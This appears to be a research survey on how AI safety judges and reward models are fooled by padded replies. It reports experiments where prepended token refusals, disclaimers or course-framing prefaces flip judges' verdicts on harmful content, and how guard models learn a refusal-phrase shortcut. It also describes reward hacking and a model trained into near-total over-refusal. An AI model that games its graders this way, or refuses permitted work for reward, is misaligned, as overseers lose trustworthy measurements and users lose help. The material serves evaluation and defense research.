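# Reward design against padded responses in model-judged safety grading

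## How model-judged safety grading works

In model-judged safety grading, one language model, called the judge, reads a request and another model's reply, then returns a verdict or score for the reply's safety. Developers rely on this method because people cannot read replies fast enough. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a single training run produced 76,800 replies, each of which needed a score. The model being trained is called the policy.

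A developer can average the judge's verdicts into a benchmark score or use them as a reward to train the policy. An error by the judge therefore either makes the benchmark score misleading or trains the policy on a wrong reward. One known source of error is padding, which is text that adds nothing the request needs but may raise the score.

### From a request to a number

Suppose the policy receives two requests. One asks for a convincing email to trick a bank's customers out of their passwords. The other, an example from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. After the policy answers both, a script pastes each request and its reply into a fixed template, adds a question, and sends the result to the judge. In *INSEP* (2026), the template ends with an instruction to answer in exactly one word, yes or no.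 The script converts that word to a 1 or a 0 and averages the scores over all the prompts.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general case as R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>, C), where X<sub>n</sub> is the set of n texts being evaluated, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps worked examples), θ is the judge's parameters, and R is the outcome. The judge grades a single reply when n = 1 and picks the better of two when n = 2. The safety judges in this section all grade one reply at a time. Much of the evidence about judges and response length comes from pairwise comparisons of general quality, so applying it to safety requires further argument.

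If the judge finds harmful content in the reply to the password request, that reply counts towards the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. A refusal in the reply about Python counts as over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is safe to answer. Developers often publish both kinds of figure. Anthropic reports harmless-response rates and over-refusal rates separately for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports both safe handling of unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. However, the main disallowed-content metric in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, "not_unsafe", covers only whether the model produced prohibited output, so a model that refused everything would do very well on it.

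In training, Lee and colleagues set the reward for harmful prompts at 1 − p<sub>harm</sub>, where p<sub>harm</sub> is the judge's probability that the reply meaningfully helps cause harm. For harmless prompts, the reward is 1 − p<sub>ref</sub>, where p<sub>ref</sub> is the judge's probability that the reply declines or deflects. So a reply to the password request with a 10% probability of harm earns 0.9, and a refusal to discuss Python earns 0.05 if the judge assigns a 95% probability that it is a refusal. One of their variants also rewards helpfulness on the harmless prompts.

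### Refusing and being harmless are different properties

A safety judge may have to decide at least three things about a reply: whether it refuses, whether it contains harmful content, and whether it helps. Rao and colleagues show that the judge can't infer the first from the second. A correct answer about the Python process and a silly refusal to give "instructions for violence" are both harmless, so checking only for harm can't distinguish them.

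They also tested the shortcut by taking classifiers trained only to detect harm and counting every "safe" verdict as a refusal. Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 64.1 at detecting refusals, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4 with a suitable prompt. On harmful requests alone, the shortcut scored 85.0, because a safe reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal.

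| | No harmful content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **States a refusal** | A plain refusal: right for the password request, over-refusal for the Python one | A sentence declining to help, followed by the harmful material anyway |
| **States no refusal** | An ordinary answer about Python, or a reply to the password request that explains how customers can spot such emails | Plain compliance with the password request |

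The top-right cell is the awkward case, and it occurs in real data. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people check 145 replies from a public collection of attacks on chat models. Ten replies that the collection had marked as refusals contained material someone could act on, mostly presented as role-play. The bottom-left cell also contains many replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counted refusal keywords in replies already labelled safe. Qwen3.5-397B had particularly high shares of safe replies with these keywords for sexual content (77.7%), violence and terrorism (70.7%) and illegal activities (70.2%). Even in those categories, more than a fifth of its safe replies matched no refusal keyword.

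Some requests do not fit the table well. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who disclose suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for help to cause harm. A grader that checks only whether the model refused may not distinguish between declining to describe a method and declining to talk to the person.

The helpfulness question identifies replies that neither refuse nor cause harm but still don't help the user. *INSEP* asks its judge whether a reply directly attempts the request rather than dodging it with a vague non-answer or a hedge. It uses a separate classifier to score harm, so that one model's quirks do not affect both scores.

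People find it easier to recognise a refusal than to recognise harmful content. When Rao and colleagues gave each reply to three annotators, agreement on Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harmful content. This probably explains part of refusal's appeal as a stand-in for safety.

### Kinds of judge

The crudest grader is a keyword matcher rather than a model. It searches for phrases such as "I cannot"; the version in *INSEP* checks the first 150 characters for 23 of them. It detects a refusal phrase, meaning a sentence that says the model declines, but does not assess whatever follows.

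A prompted judge is a general chat model with grading instructions. Under the main prompt in Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge gives two separate verdicts, REFUSAL and UNSAFE, and must still mark a reply unsafe if it starts by refusing and then supplies operational detail. Prompted judges are easy to set up and revise, but a small change in the prompt's wording can in effect produce a different judge.

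A guard model is a judge trained specifically to classify text as safe or harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one trained on more than 1.19 million examples. It labels a reply safe, controversial or unsafe, gives the category of harm, and marks on a separate line whether the reply refused. The controversial label exists because safety policies differ, and users can count these replies as safe or as unsafe. Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues test, returns a probability instead of a label. In training, a reply can then get a higher reward by shifting the probability slightly, without changing the verdict.

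A rubric judge works through a list of weighted criteria one by one. Designs vary. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5, but takes the final verdict from a separate field and does not add the scores up. Other systems do compute the reward from the criteria. (Some papers also call any grading prompt a rubric, which can confuse.)

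These judges often disagree. Zhou and colleagues ran eight of them, including a keyword matcher, on 600 unaltered replies, and all eight gave the same verdict on only 55.5%. A safety score therefore depends partly on the choice of judge, even before anyone adds text to a reply.

### How a verdict trains the policy

Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy writes several replies to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the algorithm computes the advantage of reply i as A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation, taken over the group. Training then makes every token of an above-average reply more likely and every token of a below-average reply less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The group average replaces the second trained network that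 older methods needed. Lee and colleagues use 8 replies to each of 32 prompts per step. Dividing by the standard deviation can give small and large score differences the same advantage. If one reply scores 1 and seven score 0, the top reply's advantage is about 2.6; if one scores 0.92 and seven score 0.90, it is also about 2.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that groups with nearly uniform results get larger advantages for this reason. A tiny edge from an extra disclaimer can therefore count as much as a real difference in safety, and since all tokens in a reply share one advantage, training reinforces the disclaimer along with the rest of the reply.

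Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In one borderline case, the Qwen Team rewarded a small model only for replies that their guard model classified as safe. After this training, an independent guard model rated 100% of the small model's replies safe. But the small model's refusal rate, when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. It is debatable whether this counts as reward hacking, since the replies were safe, but nobody wanted the model to refuse so often.

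### The three forms of padding

A policy can also keep its answer and add to it.

In candidate listing, the policy gives several possible answers so that one of them matches what the judge checks for. For example, when asked for the largest planet, the policy replies "Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune". A judge that checks only whether Jupiter appears will mark this correct.

Hedging words a reply so that it can support more than one answer or verdict. Asked whether 1900 was a leap year, the policy replies that it would be one under the four-year rule, although the calendar has exceptions. Both a judge expecting yes and a judge expecting no can find what they want there. (The answer is no.)

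Decorative text, such as disclaimers, moral reflections and statements of good intent, surrounds an answer and changes little except its tone. For example, when asked how long to boil an egg, the policy opens with a paragraph on using hot water responsibly.

Candidate listing and hedging help a response most obviously when the judge has a known answer to match. They apply to safety grading largely by analogy, in that a reply that both declines and complies contains what a judge is checking for in either case. There is direct evidence that decorative text can affect safety grading. Zhou and colleagues found that placing a sentence before an unchanged harmful reply could reverse the verdicts of some safety judges but had almost no effect on others.

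Models' preference for longer text was already documented in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called it verbosity bias and tested it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the doubled version 91.3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that scores from learned reward models, which imitate human preferences, rose strongly with length. On one question-answering dataset, features other than length accounted for only 2% of the reward gained in training. Those experiments concerned helpfulness. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which is somewhat closer to safety, found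 that a reward model trained on preferences for helpful and harmless replies also gave higher scores to longer ones.

### Why useful caveats and padding look alike

A filter can't identify padding by its wording alone, because whether a sentence is padding depends on the request. For example, "check with a pharmacist before combining this with other medicines" is good advice when the user asks about the dose of a painkiller, but padding when the user asks how to spell the painkiller's name.

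Length is no better a guide. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that people often favour detail and sometimes explicitly ask for it. Soumik tested padded answers and more complete ones separately, though for general quality and not for safety. When an answer was about 2.8 times longer with no gain in quality, three of five judges leaned towards the long version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one. When the longer answer was more complete, all five picked it at least 88% of the time. A flat deduction for length, one of the obvious corrections, would penalise both padded and more complete answers.

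Caveats cause errors in safety grading. Rao and colleagues studied the mistakes of an early refusal classifier and found that most of the troublesome categories were replies that complied but included warnings or caveats, so they wrote extra training examples of that type.

Disregarding caveats seems right when a judge grades operational instructions, because a warning does not remove the steps. But a reply can be harmful without giving any steps. *Who Judges the Judges?* describes a request to translate a passage that praises smoking and dismisses talk of its dangers. The benchmark labelled a faithful translation harmful, partly because it included no warning or correction. One guard model also classified the reply as harmful, while another classified it as safe. By the benchmark's reasoning, a sentence about the health risks would have been part of a safe answer, and a judge that ignored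 all caveats could not have given credit for it.

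## Added text that changes a safety verdict

An experimenter can measure how added text affects a verdict without deciding whether the text is padding, which can be hard to tell. They take a reply that a judge has already graded, add a sentence before or after it, leave the original text unchanged, and ask for a second verdict. A reply that explains how to steal a bank customer's password still does so with a disclaimer on top, so a change from "unsafe" to "safe" is almost always the judge's mistake.

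### The paired test

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on eight safety judges. They report the result as a flip rate, which is the share of correct verdicts that change when the experimenter adds text and leaves the original reply intact. For harmful replies:

flip rate = P(second verdict is safe | reply is harmful and first verdict was unsafe)

For refusals, the flip rate counts verdicts that go from safe to unsafe. Each reply is its own comparison, so differences in topic, length or authorship can't explain a change.

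Counting only the verdicts that were correct before the text was added separates a judge's bias from its errors. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats a verdict as a function of a reply's quality Q, its irrelevant attributes Z, and the context C. A judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically when Z or C changes and Q does not. If the judge misjudges Q, for example because it doesn't know that two chemicals are dangerous together, that is an error, not a bias. On the paper's benchmark, which covers general preferences rather than safety, two reward models chose the better of two unaltered answers about equally often (83.1% and 83.0%), but irrelevant changes overturned 23.3% of one model's correct choices and 11.4% of the other's.

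If the added text had no effect, both verdicts on each reply would come from the same process, so verdicts should change from unsafe to safe about as often as from safe to unsafe. McNemar's test excludes the verdicts that stayed the same and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split of 58 to 2 is very strong evidence of an effect, while 14 to 5 is weak evidence.

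Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found a similar imbalance in a related task, where judges decide whether a text supports a social stereotype. They added typos and informal spelling to 3,822 passages and compared each judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on the clean versions. Changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1. At a realistic rate of typos, Llama-3.1-8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts and Gemma-4-12B changed 1.2%. The comparison measures stability rather than correctness, because the baseline is the judge's own verdict.

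### The noise floor

A flip rate above zero doesn't show that the added text had any effect. Judges sometimes contradict themselves on identical input, and the rate at which they do so is the noise floor. If an experimenter keeps only the replies that a judge got right the first time, the judge will get a few of them wrong the second time by chance. A flip rate is therefore weak evidence of an effect unless it exceeds the noise floor.

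Setting a judge's temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely next token every time, doesn't always remove the noise in its verdicts, though many developers use this setting and assume that it does. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, repeated safety comparisons at temperature zero with 11 judges. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs, while Mixtral 8x7B changed none. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the changes partly to servers grouping incoming requests differently each time, which slightly alters the calculations and can change a verdict that was nearly tied.

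At ordinary temperatures the noise can be much larger. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the votes went against the judge's majority for that question. The models were comparing the general quality of deliberately close answers, so the rate is probably lower for a safety judge grading a plain refusal. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also reports low self-consistency across several tasks, and warns that single-run verdicts can mislead when published without a consistency figure.

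Zhou and colleagues had most of their judges score each unaltered reply three times at temperature zero, and they define the floor as the share of replies whose three verdicts were not identical. If a judge gives its less common verdict on a reply with probability q, three independent runs disagree with probability 3q(1 − q) and two runs with probability 2q(1 − q), so this floor is a fairly strict bar, one and a half times as high as a single repeat would give.

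DeepSeek-Chat was the only judge with no result above the bar. It disagreed with itself on 4.8% of replies, and no added text produced a flip rate above 3.5%, so these data can't show whether added text affects its verdicts.

### Nine additions, eight judges

The 600 replies came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on chat models. Half were harmful according to the collection's labels, and the other half were refusals. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine fixed pieces of text by hand, six to make a harmful reply sound safe and three to make a refusal sound dangerous. They added these to the replies and confirmed byte by byte that all 2,700 altered replies still contained the original. The judges were a keyword matcher, three general chat models, GPT-4o-mini under two grading prompts, and two guard models. The API fees came to less than $10.

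The table gives the flip rates in percent for every judge except the keyword matcher. The first six texts were added to harmful replies and the last three to refusals.

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
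| Opening moral reflection | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of a reasoning step | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Closing moral warning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claim that the material is for a course | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Token refusal | 19.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Lecture on the danger of the topic | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
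| Opening that names dangerous topics | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Announcement that the answer follows | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| *Noise floor* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Most kinds of added text had little effect on the verdicts. The token refusal, in which the reply declines to help, shifts to a hypothetical framing, and then gives the harmful text in full, had the largest effect. It changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and only two verdicts changed from "safe" to "unsafe". Under the same grading prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made one new mistake (0.4%) and corrected seven old ones.

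Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, was most sensitive to a preface claiming that the material was for a university course. The preface changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the rate never exceeded 1.2%, which is within its noise. So a developer can't assume that added text won't change a judge's verdicts just because the judge is a guard model. Padding that raises the score under one judge may also have no effect under another.

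Some added text made judges stricter. With the opening disclaimer, Claude caught 10 harmful replies it had otherwise missed, and with the closing moral warning, Llama Guard 4 caught 16. No verdict became more lenient in either case. A warning about dangerous content may draw attention to the danger, but the experiment can't confirm this.

How often verdicts flipped also depended on which model wrote the reply and on its topic. The token refusal changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, but 8% of those on replies from GPT-4. It changed 46% of verdicts on disinformation, 44% on sexual content, and none on the 17 replies about malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. That is plausible, but 17 replies are too few to rule out a true rate above 10% for malware.

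If one model's verdicts flip more easily than another's, added text could distort a safety ranking as well as lower every model's measured harm. The ranking of the four target models did change in places after text was added, but their original scores were so close that sampling error could account for the changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety score add text to the same replies, grade them again, and report the flip rate beside the score.

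The study used small or mid-sized chat models, not the strongest available, and the replies came from models that are several years old. A length cap cut off about 60% of the replies mid-sentence. The rates in the table apply to these judges and these nine texts, and a different sentence could do better or worse.

A judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. If it called every reply unsafe, its flip rate on harmful replies would be zero. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human-checked labels on replies to harmful requests, most of them produced under attack, and reports average accuracy only slightly better than chance. The sample is harder than usual because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Still, many of the flagged replies were harmless, which made some attacks look more successful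 than they were.

### Commentary and claims

It is debatable whether a refusal sentence changes only the style of a reply, because a reply that begins by declining makes a claim that the original did not, even if the same instructions follow. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided their nine texts into five that contain only commentary, such as disclaimers and moral reflections, and four that add a disputable claim, for instance that the model is refusing or that the material is for a course.

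Commentary changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and claims changed 6.2%. For Llama Guard 4, the figures were 1.7% and 5.3%. The higher averages for claims come mostly from one or two texts, not from claims in general. Without the token refusal, GPT-4o-mini's rate for claims falls to about 1.2%, below its rate for commentary. Nearly all of Llama Guard 4's flips from claims come from the token refusal and the course preface. These two texts combine several elements (the refusal comes with a hypothetical framing, for example), and the study didn't test them separately.

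The evidence on commentary is weaker, but commentary matters for training because a policy could add moral reflections to any reply without changing the answer. On GPT-4o-mini, the opening moral reflection moved 14 verdicts towards safe and 5 towards unsafe, a difference that could be chance. But the judge gave each of those 14 replies the same verdict all three times it graded them unaltered, so a small real effect seems likely.

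Two human annotators checked 145 items, including 100 flips, and agreed that the added text never changed the substance of the reply. They confirmed 90 of the flips as judge errors, including every flip from unsafe to safe in the sample. The other 10 were the mislabelled refusals mentioned earlier. One annotator was an author, and the other, who did not know the hypothesis, saw only 40 of the items.

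### Refusals that look dangerous

A judge could also make the opposite mistake and mark a refusal as unsafe because of the text around it. This could penalise a policy for explaining why it declines, since an explanation often mentions the danger.

None of the language models changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts on refusals, whether the added text was a lecture, a list of dangerous topics or an announcement that the requested information would follow. That announcement, however, turned all 287 of the keyword matcher's correct verdicts to "unsafe". The token refusal had no effect on the matcher, although, according to its published description, it marks replies with refusal phrases as safe. Zhou and colleagues treat the matcher as a sanity check and draw no conclusions from it.

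Added text led the two vulnerable judges to mark harmful replies as safe far more often than it led them to mark safe replies as harmful. In training, these errors would reward harmful replies with an added refusal phrase, and would seldom punish plain refusals.

### A grading prompt that covers only content

GPT-4o-mini appears twice in the table because Zhou and colleagues gave it two grading prompts. The general prompt, described earlier, already warns that a reply can start by refusing and still be unsafe, and tells the judge to grade content, not tone. The other, shorter prompt tells the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contains specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

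The flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% with the longer prompt to 1.7% with the shorter one. The longer prompt warned about this exact trick, but the warning was evidently not enough. The model and the replies were the same, so the prompt must account for the difference. It is less clear which part of the prompt caused it, because the two prompts differ in length, wording and how they define harm.

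The content-only prompt may have made the judge slightly easier to mislead with the lecture. The judge's flip rate for the lecture rose from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the lecture made it mark six refusals as unsafe. The increase isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so it may be noise. More fundamentally, the content-only prompt suits requests for operational instructions better than cases like the translated passage praising smoking, where the missing warning is itself the harm.

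### Why repeated sampling does not help

One possible remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested this by scoring altered replies three times. On GPT-4o-mini, the flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% to 18.2%, and 14.4% of the replies flipped all three times. On Llama Guard 4 with the course preface, 11.9% flipped all three times, compared with 12.3% in the single run.

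If a judge is wrong about a particular reply with probability q on each independent attempt, the majority of three attempts is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.1 this is 0.028, so voting removes most of the occasional mistakes. For q = 0.9 it is 0.972, so voting makes a mistake even more likely. Voting favors the verdict that the judge tends to give, and the added text has changed that tendency.

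Yagubyan's results fit the same account. On average, it took 11 votes to match a judge's own 50-vote majority with 95% probability, and 15 votes for the least stable questions. Repeated voting helps remove random variation, but the 50-vote majority can itself be biased.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation ρ between errors in a judge's repeated votes on the same item. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that the votes on each item are all right or all wrong. In their model, each item has its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and almost every item has a probability near 0 or 1, so more votes can't change much. For Qwen3 judges, ρ was between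 0.944 and 0.972, and the smallest judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. These were judgments of general quality, but the same arithmetic applies to safety.

Added text can also make a judge less consistent. When scoring the same reply repeatedly, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of unaltered replies and 10.0% of those with the token refusal. Repeated scoring could therefore help identify replies that may deserve a closer look with this judge. It wouldn't work for Llama Guard 4, which gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.3% of altered replies and was consistently wrong about those whose verdicts changed because of the added text.

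### How guard models learn the shortcut

A refusal sentence can outweigh the harmful text after it when a guard model judges a response. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the training data. Developers often build this data by collecting safe replies from models trained to refuse harmful requests and harmful replies from models without that training. As a result, almost every refusal in the data is labeled "harmless".

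WildGuardMix, the training set for the guard model WildGuard, contains 21,286 replies to harmful requests. All 10,651 refusals among them are labeled harmless, compared with about 22% of the replies that comply. GR-Train, the dataset behind the GuardReasoner family of guard models, has 19,750 refusals to harmful requests, of which only 114 (0.58%) are labeled harmful. So replies that decline to help but then give the harmful material anyway are missing from one dataset and very rare in the other. A model in training can do well on both by learning the refusal-phrase shortcut, which is to treat any reply containing a refusal phrase as harmless.

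To test whether guard models had learned this, Feng and colleagues inserted six sentences, one at a time, into harmful replies and changed nothing else. Three were refusals of the kind most common in WildGuardMix. The other three were controls: an announcement that the information follows, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an unrelated fact about geography. The controls are needed because any inserted sentence might slightly change a classifier's output.

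They count a failure when at least one of the three sentences changes a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". They then divide the number of failures by the number of all harmful replies, including those the guard had already missed. The table shows these rates in percent on WildGuard's own test set, with the sentences placed at the start of the reply.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
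|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not public | 18.09 | 4.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not public | 6.38 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not public | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not public | 6.03 | 3.90 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
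| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because it caught only 67.4% of the harmful replies before anyone added a sentence, so the failures amount to about 56% of its correct verdicts. Adding a single apologetic refusal was enough to reach this rate. For the larger Qwen3Guard, refusals caused only about two percentage points more failures than the controls did.

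The two models at the bottom of the table were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 adds 5,200 synthetic safe replies that are more varied, including ones that explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject. With these added, refusals are no longer the main kind of safe reply, which may be why these guards rely on them less.

This comparison is consistent with the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in size, architecture and method. A stronger test, which Feng and colleagues didn't run, would retrain WildGuard with harmful replies that begin with refusals and see whether the failures disappear. Their explanation also covers only guard models, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o-mini's weakness has the same origin.

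Other results suggest that the guards respond to a refusal's meaning, not just to certain words. WildGuard's failure rate was 4.63% when Feng and colleagues gave it only a fragment of a refusal, and it rose in steps to 21.35% for the complete sentence. A fragment that mentioned fulfilling the request without declining it had no effect. Different wordings worked on different guards, so filtering out one phrase would offer little protection.

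Checking only the start of the reply would not help either. On the Aegis2 test set, WildGuard's failure rate was 54.82% for refusals at the start and 59.39% for refusals at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B's failure rate rose from 8.12% to 39.09%. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by six or seven percentage points on average.

Five of the guards also label whether a reply is a refusal, and this label often stayed correct. When a refusal sentence changed the larger Qwen3Guard's harm verdict, it changed the refusal label only 18.6% of the time. In most cases where the harm verdict changed, the guard reported that the model had complied with a harmful request but that the reply was harmless. A developer could send replies with this combination of labels to another judge. This would work less well for WildGuard, where 61.6% of the harm verdict changes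 came with a false refusal label.

### Suppressing the parts behind the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from guard models without retraining them, by finding the internal components that produce it and switching them off.

It starts with up to 300 training examples where a refusal sentence changes the guard's verdict, plus 150 ordinary examples of refusal and compliance. The guard's weights stay fixed. Each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward layers gets a gate that is either open or closed, and an optimiser adjusts the gates to minimise

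L = 10 · L<sub>keep</sub> + L<sub>shortcut</sub> + 10 · L<sub>sparse</sub>

The first term is small when the components with open gates reproduce the guard's normal, correct outputs. The second is small when the other components, run on their own, reproduce the mistaken verdicts. The third penalises the number of these other components, so that the method removes as few as possible. The researchers then set the weights of those components to zero, and the guard runs at its usual speed.

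They applied this repair to the seven guards in the table that were not trained on Aegis2. The average failure rate for refusals at the start of a reply fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. Before the repair, the control sentences caused failures in the same guards at an average rate of about 4.2%, so little of the effect specific to refusals seems to remain. WildGuard improved most, from 37.72% to 2.85%, after losing 8.6% of its components.

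The repair also reduced failures in conditions outside the optimisation. The examples had refusals only at the start, but the failure rate for refusals at the end fell from 12.17% to 2.82%. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the optimisation, the average failure rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The smaller GuardReasoner did worst, still failing on 11.70% of WildGuard's test set.

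Ordinary performance changed only slightly. The average F1 score for detecting harm fell from 75.26 to 74.96, and the share of genuine refusals the guards recognised fell from 98.88% to 96.89%. The guards also caught more harmful replies (76.70%, up from 71.63%). Since F1 didn't rise, they must have flagged more harmless replies too, and a developer who wants to avoid over-refusal should check for that.

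Switching off only attention heads in WildGuard left a failure rate of 16.01%, while switching off only neurons brought it to zero but reduced the guard's F1 score from 75.85 to 41.56. Switching off components also requires access to the weights, so it can't repair a judge that is available only through an API. A new grading prompt can repair such a judge if the judge accepts one. Neither study trained a policy against its repaired judge.

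### Earlier results on apologies, length and style

Two studies from March 2025 found related problems in older judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which of two replies was safer or whether they were tied. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology that also declined the request.

The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points. Neither larger models nor judges that agreed more with human annotators were consistently more robust.

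The effect was much smaller when the replies came from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's replies raised its win rate by at most 15 points, and by 6 or less for five of the judges. This is probably because judges usually decide based on real differences between replies, so an apology matters most when the replies are otherwise similar. This may often happen in reinforcement learning, because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, and those replies may differ very little. These results don't show whether a policy would then learn to refuse for reward.

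Length had little effect on these safety judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model rephrase replies at greater length without changing their meaning. When the judges compared a reply with its longer version, most were neutral or preferred the shorter one, by as much as 25 points for GPT-4 Turbo. When the replies came from different models, the extra length shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. We therefore can't assume that safety judges share the preference for longer text that Zheng and colleagues found in judges of helpfulness. An invented citation tended to count against a reply, and a closing offer of further help made little difference.

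Combining different models worked better than repeating one. The best panel had three judges, one of which favored the first position and another the second. It was much less sensitive to added text than most single judges, but apologies still affected it.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of whole replies instead of adding text to them. A language model rewrote 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals.

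Bullet points made almost no difference, but stories raised the share of harmful replies that HarmBench's classifier missed from 12% to 36%, and ShieldGemma's share from 50% to 70%. WildGuard's share rose from 2% to 12%, which is only five more replies. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harmful stories, but it wrongly flagged more harmless ones (18% against 12%).

This design is less strict than adding a sentence to an intact reply, because a story can blur or drop a detail that made the original useful to an attacker. A label of harmful or harmless would not record that loss, so some of the judges' leniency towards stories may have been justified.

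## Listing several answers and hedging between them

A list of candidate answers may include the correct one, whereas a token refusal can mislead a judge without adding anything true to a reply. If the correct answer is Jupiter, a judge that only checks whether the reply mentions it is right to pass "Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune". The scoring rule is at fault, so a stronger judge applying it would give the same reward.

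### Why a longer list pays

Suppose the reward is 1 if any answer in the reply is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability that the reply contains a correct answer, and adding an answer can't lower that probability.

For example, suppose a question has one correct answer and the policy has four candidates, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The remaining 0.15 belongs to answers outside these four. Only one candidate can be right, so the probabilities add, and the expected reward is 0.40 for listing one answer, 0.65 for two, 0.80 for three and 0.85 for all four. But a user who reads the longest list and picks the first answer is right only 40% of the time.

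If some of the policy's sampled replies list several answers and others give only one, the lists will match more often, and GRPO will reinforce them even if the policy never reasons about which replies score better.

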